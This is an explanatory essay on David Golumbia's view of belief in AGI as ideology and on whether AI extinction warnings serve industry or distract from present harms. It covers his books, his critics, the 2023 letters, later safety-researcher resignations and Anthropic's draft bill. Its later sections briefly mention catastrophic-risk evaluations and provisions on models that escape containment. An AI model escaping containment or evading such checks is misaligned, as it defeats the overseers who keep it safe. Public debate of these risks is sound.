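# David Golumbia's critique of artificial general intelligence and AI extinction warnings

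## Who was David Golumbia, and what did he write about AI?

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American scholar of digital culture. He argued that much enthusiasm for computers carries right-wing politics with it, often without the enthusiasts noticing. He extended that view to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and treated belief in it as an ideology. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that could do most or all of the mental work that people can do.

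Critics of the AI industry often also charge that warnings of human extinction by AI are hype that helps the companies building AI and hides the damage their systems already do. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), for example, contains a complaint about "hype about hypothetical existential risks". Golumbia's own part in making this second charge is hard to document.

### Career and books

Golumbia's staff page, VCU Department of English's *David Golumbia*, lists a BA from Oberlin College, a PhD from the University of Pennsylvania, and research interests that include linguistics, philosophy and contemporary American literature. He worked in financial software in the 1990s, before his academic career. Gerard (2023), an obituary by a friend and fellow critic of cryptocurrency, describes him as broadly believing that social media, the internet and computers had each been a mistake.

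Golumbia joined the English department at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) in 2010 and helped to start its programme in media, art and text (VCU Department of English, *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia*, 2023). He also edited reviews on digital culture for *boundary 2*, a journal of literature and theory. Shortly before he died, his colleagues there elected him to the six-person team that was to run the journal (De Boever, *In Memoriam*, 2023).

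His first book, *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), attacks what he called computationalism, the belief that minds and societies are fundamentally computational. Linguistics was one of his main cases. De Vries and Lovink (2023), in *David Golumbia, In Memoriam*, quote him describing computational approaches to language as "ideological programs", driven by a need to show that people can formalise language and that whatever resists formalising has little value. Golumbia granted that computers give individual users new powers, but he also asked what happens when corporations, governments and schools adopt computationalism as a working philosophy. In an essay in his honour for b2o, the journal's online arm, Jeanette Vigliotti King quotes his statement in the book that "we have to learn how to critique even that which helps us", which describes his method well.

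*The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016) is short and more polemical. It grew out of a talk Golumbia gave in Amsterdam in 2014. He argues that supporters of the digital currency depend to a surprising extent on far-right political thought, and he traces their ideas about central banks through American anti-government movements such as the John Birch Society. The book brought him a wider audience, mostly because cryptocurrency prices rose and then collapsed after he wrote it.

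Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism* came out in November 2024, fourteen months after his death. According to the publisher's description, reprinted in Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism* (2025), its thesis is that right-wing ideology was part of the technical and social construction of the digital world from the start. Golumbia's cases are the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, the habit of comparing the internet to the printing press, the campaigns for free software and free culture, and the links between digital activism and the far right.

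Publishers Weekly gave *Cyberlibertarianism* a mixed review, calling it "hit-or-miss". Patrick D. Anderson, who studies the activists known as cypherpunks, criticized it harshly and at length in *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, published in Logos, but praised Golumbia's 2009 book as far more rigorous.

### What he meant by cyberlibertarianism

Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, introduced the word in a 1997 article, "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community". He was reacting to a 1994 manifesto, the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", which the futurist Alvin Toffler co-wrote. Winner thought it combined an "ecstatic enthusiasm" for life lived through electronics with right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom, economics and politics.

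Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called this outlook "The Californian Ideology" in 1995, and the journalist Paulina Borsook called it "technolibertarianism" in 2000. Golumbia kept Winner's term because he thought "The Californian Ideology" made the outlook sound peculiar to California and "technolibertarianism" left out what is specifically digital about it.

Golumbia uses "cyberlibertarianism" in a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it is the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond the oversight of democratic governments. He read out almost the same definition at a *boundary 2* conference in 2022, and Marx (2023) reproduces the passage in *Roundup remembering David Golumbia*.

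The words "is or should be" cover two claims that Golumbia calls "in real ways incompatible". Digital advocates sometimes say that governments *cannot* regulate the internet, and at other times that governments *must not*, because regulation would destroy something valuable. If laws really had no effect on the internet, nobody would need to campaign against particular ones. This argument works well against people who switch between the two claims when it suits them, but less well against people who believe that regulation will fail to achieve its aim and do damage in the process, which is a coherent position that people hold about plenty of other laws.

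In the wide sense, cyberlibertarianism is a set of slogans and rhetorical habits that shape how the public talks about technology. Golumbia hesitates to call it a belief system, since that would suggest the parts fit together. His example is privacy and openness. Political thinkers have long recognised that the two can conflict, and that courts and legislatures have to weigh them case by case. An emergency doctor, for instance, may need a child's medical records without the parents' consent. The digital writers he criticises call for maximum privacy at some times and maximum openness at others, without acknowledging that anyone has to choose between them.

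A person can therefore spread cyberlibertarian ideas without being a libertarian. Golumbia thought the real danger was that people who oppose right-wing politics end up defending the freedom of companies like Google to do as they wish, while public education, labour conditions and the regulation of business go undiscussed. In the 2016 book he had described the underlying faith that freedom emerges by itself as digital technology develops, so any attempt to interfere with that development must be an attack on freedom.

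Golumbia is also most open to criticism when he uses the label in its wide sense. Anderson, in Logos, notes that he applies it to Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union, Wikipedia, Edward Snowden and Peter Thiel, among others. Golumbia calls the outlook "inchoate", meaning that its leading figures often do not declare their politics. Anderson objects that this lets Golumbia assign beliefs to people without reading what they wrote. Anderson checked dozens of the book's citations and reports problems with most of them. In one case, Golumbia had confused two lawsuits over surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Anderson is not neutral, since the book criticises one of his articles, but anyone can check the error about the lawsuits.

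Galloway's *The Uses of Disorder* (2024) is much friendlier to Golumbia. Galloway thinks Golumbia gathered a great deal of evidence and was right about the main point, that supposedly leaderless digital systems are a new form of power. Yet he too found the label easy to accept for Elon Musk and Thiel but harder to accept for the writer Cory Doctorow or the researcher danah boyd. Since both an admirer and an opponent had this difficulty, the concept is probably too broad when it covers people like Doctorow and boyd.

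Golumbia argues that democracies must have the power to decide which technologies are good for their citizens, and that they need legislatures, regulators and courts that can act on the decision. They could license a technology, regulate it heavily or abolish it, and he notes that each option has its own scholarly literature. He complains that cyberlibertarian talk has muted these options so thoroughly that many people do not realise they exist. Even Anderson grants that this main argument looks reasonable at first sight. The argument does not depend on how capable a technology is, so it would apply equally to a chatbot or a currency.

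### The vocabulary of the AI debate

AGI has no agreed definition, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* emphasizes. It quotes the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is based on economic output, while others are based on the range of a system's mental abilities, so a system could meet one and not the other. Older discussions, including some about Golumbia, use "strong AI" for roughly the same idea.

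An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will survive but suffer a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, according to Current Affairs' critical essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which received large donations from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy backer of research on AI risk.

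*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now, though people dispute how heavily. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* gives a mild formulation, in which the long-term future is one of the most important considerations in ethics. Critics at Schneier on Security describe a "dogmatic" version, which a person can reject while accepting the mild one. Its holders would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction.

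The *AI safety community* is the loose group of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It overlaps considerably with two other groups. Effective altruists try to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism spread largely through their movement. Rationalists, a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions. The overlap is not total, since someone who expects dangerous AI within their lifetime can worry about it for the sake of people now alive, without any special theory about the far future.

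### His writing on AI

The known list of Golumbia's writing on AI is short and incomplete. The main item is the essay "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". Its exact date is uncertain, but it came after his 2016 book on Bitcoin. The account here relies on a summary by the host of the podcast Parallax Views, who interviewed Golumbia about the essay. According to the host, Golumbia connected enthusiasm for AGI with claims about race and IQ, and called the popular conception of AI philosophically incoherent. The summary is decent evidence of what he thought, but it is a poor guide to his reasoning because it condenses the argument and mixes the essay with the interview.

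The second item is "ChatGPT Should Not Exist", from December 2022, just after OpenAI released the chatbot. Even less information is available about this one. The notes to *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism w/ Chris Gilliard*, a Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode about Golumbia's last book, give only the title and month, not his argument for why ChatGPT should not exist. The title fits his view that a democracy may abolish a technology.

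The argument about extinction reached the front pages in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems (the pause letter). In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority (the extinction statement). Morozov (2023) reports in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* that more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed the extinction statement.

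Golumbia was alive when both letters were published. He reportedly criticised such warnings in Substack essays that year, but searches by subject did not find the essays, and no comment by him on either letter has been found.

His circumstances partly explain this. Friends saw him at a *boundary 2* event in April 2023. In August he wrote to Gerard that he had been sick for about two months and had "had to pull back from almost everything". His illness therefore began around June, within weeks of the extinction statement, and he needed what strength he had left for his unfinished book. The missing remarks are unlikely to be on Twitter, where he had argued often and heatedly, because he posted what he called his final tweet in December 2022.

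None of this proves that he kept silent. The tribute that Marx published the week Golumbia died recommends several of his articles and mentions no 2023 essay on AI. But it also leaves out his two earlier AI essays, so the omission is weak evidence that he didn't write one in 2023.

Golumbia died of cancer on 14 September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so his views on AI don't cover the systems and policies that came later.

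The contents page of Golumbia's posthumous book, *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), lists seven chapters and an epilogue, none of them on AI. Galloway names AI as the one subject that Golumbia overlooked in a long and thorough book, and guesses that he left it out because it would have made the book much longer.

Galloway then makes his own connection between the book and AI. He argues that today's AI is cyberlibertarian because companies need enormous amounts of supposedly free data to build it, and they get that data by treating copyright and ownership as obstacles. This is a plausible extension of the book, but it concerns how companies make existing AI systems. Judging from the interview summary, Golumbia's criticism of AGI was about why people believe in a machine that does not yet exist.

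## Why did he call belief in AGI an ideology?

Golumbia thought that people believe in AGI largely because of assumptions about minds and power that they have never examined. His case comes down to four claims:

1. Computationalism treats the mind as a kind of computer.
2. Intelligence then looks like a single quantity, and a machine could have more of it than any person.
3. People have long used a supposed quantity of this kind to rank races.
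4. The hope for a supremely intelligent machine therefore carries political ideas with it, which the people who hold that hope may not notice.

The evidence that Golumbia made these claims is uneven. His 2009 book sets out the claim about minds at length and much of the claim about politics, but it discusses computers in general. The claim about race comes from "The Great White Robot God", so it rests on the podcast host's second-hand summary. No source shows Golumbia arguing that intelligence looks like a single quantity. That claim is a reconstruction, included because it is hard to connect computers to IQ without it.

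Golumbia used "ideology" to mean a mistaken belief that goes unquestioned and benefits somebody. When the University of Virginia, where he then taught, publicised the book, it called computationalism "a nearly invisible ideology", meaning that people take it for common sense and so don't argue about it. Marilyn Lombardi, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2010), writes that in Golumbia's view computationalism has served authoritarian regimes and technocrats since the Enlightenment.

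### The mind as a computer

Golumbia described computationalism as a new version of an old belief that something like rational calculation can account for the whole world, including minds and societies. He himself thought that "the brain is analog; language is analog; society and politics are analog". Bill Benzon quotes both passages in a hostile essay, *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics* (2016). By "analog" Golumbia meant graded and fuzzy. For instance, a speaker's intonation when asking a question can suggest more or less doubt, and no rule fixes the point where one meaning becomes another.

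His best evidence that this was an ideology comes from the history of machine translation, which he tells in *Computationalist Linguistics*, a chapter of the 2009 book. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver, inspired by wartime codebreaking, suggested that a computer could translate a Chinese book by treating it as an English book written in code. But Golumbia points out that the codebreaking machines only recovered the German text, which people still had to translate. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who knew a great deal about languages, had already told Weaver that word boundaries in different languages were too vague for such a scheme to be promising. Weaver was disappointed and turned to other engineers instead.

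Golumbia saw the same habit in later researchers, who assumed that something worked like a computer and then waited for exceptions. This describes Weaver fairly but is less damning of a whole field, since scientists generally start from a guess and see where it fails. Golumbia also concedes that computational linguists often test exaggerated claims in practice.

One of Golumbia's examples is a researcher who learned from failure. In the late 1960s, Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at MIT, a program that could discuss toy blocks in written English and move them around. A user could tell it that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and it would build one. Golumbia objected that SHRDLU had acquired only a formal definition, with none of what English speakers associate with steeples, such as churches. Winograd came to similar doubts and gave the project up, but Golumbia complained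 that the rest of the field took little notice.

Benzon, who studied under the machine translation pioneer David Hays, has a good answer to the point about analog brains. Engineers have worked hard to get digital computers to approximate graded and fuzzy things, so a digital machine may still imitate what an analog brain does. Benzon adds that he and Hays worked on computers and language without believing that calculation explains everything. By the same reasoning, a person could work on AGI without being a computationalist.

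Still, the belief was there at the start of AI research. In a 1956 report, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, quote him in *The Myth of AGI* (2025).

### Race and IQ

According to Parallax Views, Golumbia was spurred to write "The Great White Robot God" by the New Atheists, a group of writers against religion, and by Sam Harris in particular. Harris had become caught up in the argument over race and IQ, in which some people claim that differences between racial groups in average test scores are partly inborn. Golumbia thought enthusiasm for AGI fitted with that argument.

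IQ scores are the likely connection between belief in AGI and race science. Someone who thinks one number captures a person's intelligence can easily imagine a machine with a higher number, and may also find it natural to compare groups of people by that number. But someone can believe in AGI as OpenAI defines it, in economic terms, and still think IQ tests are worthless. The link to race science is therefore plausible for people who think of intelligence as a single scale. Golumbia would have had to show that most believers in AGI think of it that way, and the podcast description gives no sign of how he would have done so.

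Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal connect AGI and race differently, through how people imagine machines. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarizes their argument. In their view, White European and North American culture tends to credit White people with intelligence, professionalism and power, so people in that culture imagine an intelligent machine as White. This applies particularly to general intelligence, which the culture often treats as a White attribute and the AI field treats as its main goal. Cave and Dihal also think that White audiences cannot imagine Black machines surpassing them. Their argument concerns how designers and novelists portray machines. Even if it is entirely right, it doesn't show whether AGI is possible or why engineers expect it.

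Hanna and Bender recommend Golumbia's essay alongside a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres whose title links AGI to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. So scholars who study AI take the essay seriously. But Hanna and Bender don't restate his reasoning, so their recommendation doesn't supply the missing step between AGI and IQ.

### From logic to politics

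Golumbia's political claim begins with the experience of using a computer, in which the user commands and the machine obeys. In a passage that PopMatters' *The Cultural Logic of Computation* quotes, he argued that this encouraged dreams of "individual domination and mastery". He thought people who get used to such control start to see the world, and other people, as something to operate. He also thought that the rationalism behind computing concealed contempt for whatever in human history is not logical, and a wish for an "absolutist leader" whose will overrides all calculation.

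The quoted passages are about computers, so applying them to AGI is again an inference. It is an easy one to make, since a machine cleverer than everybody would be an obvious candidate for absolute leader. According to the podcast description, Golumbia thought that Silicon Valley and the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up mostly online, both revered rationality and looked down on emotion.

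Reviewers found this part of the 2009 book the least convincing. Golumbia made much of the fact that the linguist Noam Chomsky, an anarchist who opposes hierarchies in society, devised a famous "hierarchy" of grammars. Benzon replied that Chomsky's hierarchy only sorts grammars by what they can generate, and that one grammar has no power over another. Lombardi, in a mostly favourable review, noticed a similar slip when Golumbia moved from the concentration of power in computer networks to Nazi concentration camps "on the strength of a single word".

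Auerbach, in *Cultural Illogic*, more harshly calls the method guilt by association. He quotes a passage in which Golumbia groups mechanical views of the mind with conservative thinkers such as Hobbes and Machiavelli, and contrasts them with liberal philosophy. Golumbia's list of liberals includes Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party. A classification this unreliable can't show that a mechanical view of the mind leads to right-wing politics.

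### Do people's stated views count?

Anderson complains in Logos that Golumbia, in *Cyberlibertarianism*, groups unlike people together, neglects what they have written, and treats their stated views as a cover for their real ones. For example, Golumbia discusses Edward Snowden for about forty pages without citing anything Snowden wrote, including his memoir. When Snowden comes across as less partisan than his allies, Golumbia suggests this "may be more appearance than fact". Anderson thinks Golumbia was more careful in 2009, when he distinguished people who are simply enthusiastic about technology from people who see it as the place where political struggles now happen.

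Anderson's review concerns the book, but part of its complaint also applies to what Golumbia said about AGI. Golumbia argued that the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies the dangers of advanced AI, "dovetails" with the alt-right. The podcast host notes that Yudkowsky steadfastly keeps his distance from that movement. Golumbia also called the Singularity crankery. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses that term for a moment he expects, when machine intelligence will surpass ours and transform human life. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman machines and Yudkowsky fears that they will kill everyone, so a single ideology that covers both men can include only a few shared beliefs.

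The charge of neglecting people's writings is harder to apply here, because the podcast description doesn't show what Golumbia had read by Yudkowsky. He also has a reasonable defence on the matter of stated views, since a person can sincerely reject the alt-right and still spread a picture of intelligence that the alt-right finds useful. But the only way to establish that Yudkowsky's ideas fit with the alt-right's is to go through what he wrote and show where they do.

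### What is religious about it?

The "quasi-religious veneration" that Parallax Views describes is of rationality, whereas the essay's title refers to a god. Writers who compare AGI to religion may have in mind a prophecy (the great change is near), a promise of salvation (the machine will end disease, poverty or death) or an all-powerful being who will judge or rescue us. Hanna and Bender mostly mean the last. They describe believers who expect a "robot god" either to bring limitless abundance or to wipe out humanity, and report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office.

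Golumbia had made his own argument about salvation in 2009, when he wrote about machine translation. Weaver had written that translators and engineers were building a "Tower of Anti-Babel", which would lead part of the way back to a time when all people could talk freely together. Golumbia took this literally enough to place Weaver in a Christian tradition about the end of history, with the computer as a "redemptive technology" that undoes the Fall. This reading seems overdone, because Weaver called that earlier time "mythical", was pessimistic about translating literature, and hoped mainly to translate large volumes of technical writing.

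Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, combines religion and race much more systematically in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019). He starts from the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci calls popular books "Apocalyptic AI" when researchers use them to promise a paradise of intelligent machines and, eventually, minds uploaded into machine bodies. He finds these promises almost identical to those of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Ali objects that Geraci leaves out race. He argues that Christian ideas about the end of the world developed together with the Crusades and the conquest of the Americas, when Europeans defined themselves as fully human in contrast to Muslims and colonised peoples.

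Ali ties this history to what he calls "White Crisis", the anxiety of a dominant white group when others challenge its position. For centuries, the dividing line ran between Europeans, who counted as human, and everyone else. As more people successfully claim to be human, he suggests, the line shifts to separate a "transhuman" white West from everyone else, who are merely human. On this account, talk of existential risk is a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for keeping white power. Ali says that White Crisis is one of several causes of interest in these technologies.

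This is Ali's argument, and there is no sign that Golumbia held it. Judging from the summary, Golumbia's essay was mainly about enthusiasm for AGI, while Ali also writes about warnings. Ali's evidence for the present day is mostly that the people involved are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, but the same was true of many scientific fields whose findings held up. His definition of apocalyptic belief also includes fears of nuclear war and climate change, which resemble prophecies and have plenty of evidence behind them. A belief's resemblance to religion is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it.

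### Morozov's "AGI-ism"

Morozov, a longstanding critic of Silicon Valley, published the clearest version of the argument that belief in AGI is an ideology in June 2023. He defines "A.G.I.-ism" as the belief that AGI is inevitable and will be good for everyone once it is made safe. He argues that this belief is an offshoot of neoliberalism, the view that markets and private firms should run as much of society as possible. His argument does not involve race or religion.

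Morozov thinks the two creeds share three biases. The first is the assumption that private companies do things better than public bodies. His example is Uber, which offered cities cheap rides, then raised prices once investors wanted their money back. People who had given up buses and trains had to pay the higher fares. The second is a preference for adapting to bad conditions over changing them, as when a start-up offered Chicago commuters rewards for avoiding rush hour while the subway stayed underfunded. The third is putting efficiency before every other purpose. Morozov writes that an AGI that learned about hospitals from their financial accounts might never work out what the Hippocratic oath is for.

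AGI's promoters treat intelligence as a quantity inside individual heads, whereas Morozov thinks it depends just as much on institutions. It is easier to be clever on a fellowship at the Library of Congress than while working several jobs in a town without a bookstore. If he is right, funding schools and libraries is also a way to increase intelligence, and the rush to build AGI may draw attention away from them.

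Morozov's version is stronger than Golumbia's because so little of it depends on AGI being impossible. He argues that even a perfectly safe AGI would not deliver what its promoters promise. Some parts of this argument are testable predictions, such as that AI systems miss the purposes that institutions don't write down, but he offers little evidence for them. Still, he is arguing about consequences, so an opponent knows what would count against him.

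### What if AGI is possible?

Where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Piccinini (2009) writes in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* that which version of computationalism is correct, if any, "depends on how the brain works". The politics of the people who believe it are irrelevant to that question. AGI is even less vulnerable to Golumbia's critique, because a machine could do most of the mental work that people do without working the way a brain does. AGI could therefore still arrive even if Golumbia is right that the brain is not a computer.

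The origins of a belief matter more when nothing else supports it. If the only reason to expect AGI were that the idea flatters people who are proud of their intelligence, pointing this out would remove the reason. That argument was fairly strong in 2009, when there was little progress to point to, but it is much weaker now. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects are only a part of human work and 41.3% is less than half of them, so this is not yet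 AGI by OpenAI's definition. But it is fast progress on the kind of work that definition covers, and people can expect AGI on that basis without venerating anything.

Golumbia's own forecasts have also been inaccurate. In the 2009 book he saw good reasons to doubt that computers would ever "speak human language". He thought that programs which could write baseball reports from statistics were probably close to the limit, and that the attempt to make computers display human intelligence was untenable for similar reasons. Chatbots now converse fluently about nearly anything. His defenders could say that chatbots learn to do this statistically from huge amounts of text, and Golumbia had partly exempted statistical methods from his criticism. The success of those methods also supports his view that language is not a tidy code of rules. But his forecast was still wrong, since he expected no kind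 of program to produce free-form speech. Auerbach had also warned in his review that neural networks were at least as troubling politically as the older methods, because companies used them for the data mining that worried Golumbia.

"ChatGPT Should Not Exist" might have shown how he responded to all this, but only the title is available here, and it doesn't show that he thought ChatGPT was a failure. He may have thought it worked well enough to be harmful.

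The best reply on Golumbia's behalf is that he objected to both the concept of AGI and its politics, and benchmark scores don't settle either objection. If an agent completes 41.3% of a set of freelance projects, it doesn't follow that intelligence is one quantity, that people should be ranked by it, or that the companies building such agents should decide what happens to the freelancers. This reply is right about the politics, and those questions become more pressing as machines become more capable. But it is only half right about the concept. If Golumbia meant that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning, he has a case, and it would help if people who expect AGI named the tasks they have in mind. Once they do, the charge of incoherence no longer applies, and their belief becomes a forecast about machines that further tests can confirm or refute.

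## Do extinction warnings serve the industry and hide present harms?

### The two letters

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Independent experts were to develop shared safety protocols during the pause, and governments might also intervene. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signers, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, put the eventual number above 30,000. The labs kept training, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

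The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, from May 2023, is much vaguer. Its signers agree, in one 22-word sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as signers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The statement doesn't commit signers to any action, so a lab leader could sign it without changing any plans.

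Golumbia is not known to have commented on either letter, and his reported remarks on Yudkowsky are about politics, not company profits. The charge that the warnings are hype therefore has to come from other critics.

### What the critics said

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker added that such talk distracts the public and regulators from present harms, such as exploited workers and stolen data. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning might help companies sell products without making people less worried about bias, or it might take funding away from work on bias without earning any company money.

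Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made both claims more carefully in a 2023 essay for Undark. He knew many of the signers and thought most of them sincerely feared extinction, but he argued that discussing a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company far less than fixing biased or error-prone products, which takes staff and annoys shareholders. He also called doomsaying "great marketing", reasoning that if AI could end humanity, businesses will worry about being left behind without it and governments will worry about China getting there first. He argued that the warnings distract from present harms because money and attention are finite, which the signers seemed to admit when they chose the word "priority".

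Critics of the pause letter concentrated on what it left out. Émile Torres complained that it ignored the harm companies like OpenAI had already done, and cited the poverty wages of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT. The letter's first citation was a paper Emily Bender had co-written on the dangers of language models, but her concerns had nothing to do with AI becoming too powerful. The letter did mention some nearer harms, though. In a passage that Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* quotes, its writers first ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, then ask about nonhuman minds and loss of control.

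### Do the companies gain?

Extinction talk can be useful to AI companies, and Bristow and colleagues list several ways. It makes products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and lets executives dominate discussions about regulation. It may also lead governments to adopt burdensome rules that lock in the advantages of large firms, or to regulate hypothetical future systems and leave existing products alone. Academics and campaigners can promote all these interests without meaning to.

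It is harder to show that the warnings have brought in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked each premise of the argument and found no evidence that the warnings had done so. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also point out that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their assessment is not neutral. But none of the critics above measured whether the warnings raised investment.

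The critics can point out that Altman and other lab leaders signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. Calo also noted that Altman had warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome, which fits poorly with wanting governments to prevent extinction. But a lab leader who is truly afraid may also keep building, thinking that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes this dilemma and reports that the companies are developing AI at full speed "even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

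Many signers had nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, signed the pause letter (Fortune, 2023). The extinction statement's signers included a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice. Calo's point about marketing does apply to scientists, since their research looks important if the technology could end the world. It fits Geoffrey Hinton less well, because he left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about the risks, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

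### The resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. In a post on X he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By his account, many executives and senior researchers use moderate language with the press and admit to more fear in private. If the fear were marketing, they would express more of it in public than in private.

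Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to raise the value of either.

Two senior Anthropic researchers backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Both men were employed at Anthropic when they spoke, so they gave up less than Coxon did. Senior staff also usually have the most to gain from a high valuation.

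Others had left with similar warnings. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. That July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Senior people also signed, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

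Bengio went further on 8 October 2026 and urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. Extinction talk supposedly benefits these companies partly by helping them recruit, but one of the best-known people issuing the warnings was trying to draw staff away from them.

The resignations are good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. They don't show that the forecasts are right, and a company can still profit from an employee's honest fear. Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days, but that proves little either. Lichtenberg compares it to an "availability cascade", the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

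The political reaction was hardly what a company would want. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies facing regulation have an obvious reason to offer politicians their own draft of the law. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess AI companies for catastrophic risks, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects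 they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

The government would also find it hard to block a dangerous model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft bill contains no matching instruction to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

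Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the text "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" and promised to revise the wording on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for.

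This is the clearest evidence that a company which warns of catastrophe will also try to shape the rules in its own favour. But in 2023, one of the critics' fears was burdensome regulation that would keep competitors out, whereas Anthropic's draft would be fairly easy on the whole industry. Some of the angriest objections also came from AI safety advocates, including Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry". If the safety community existed to serve the companies, it would have had no reason to object.

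### Do readers stop caring about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim directly. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

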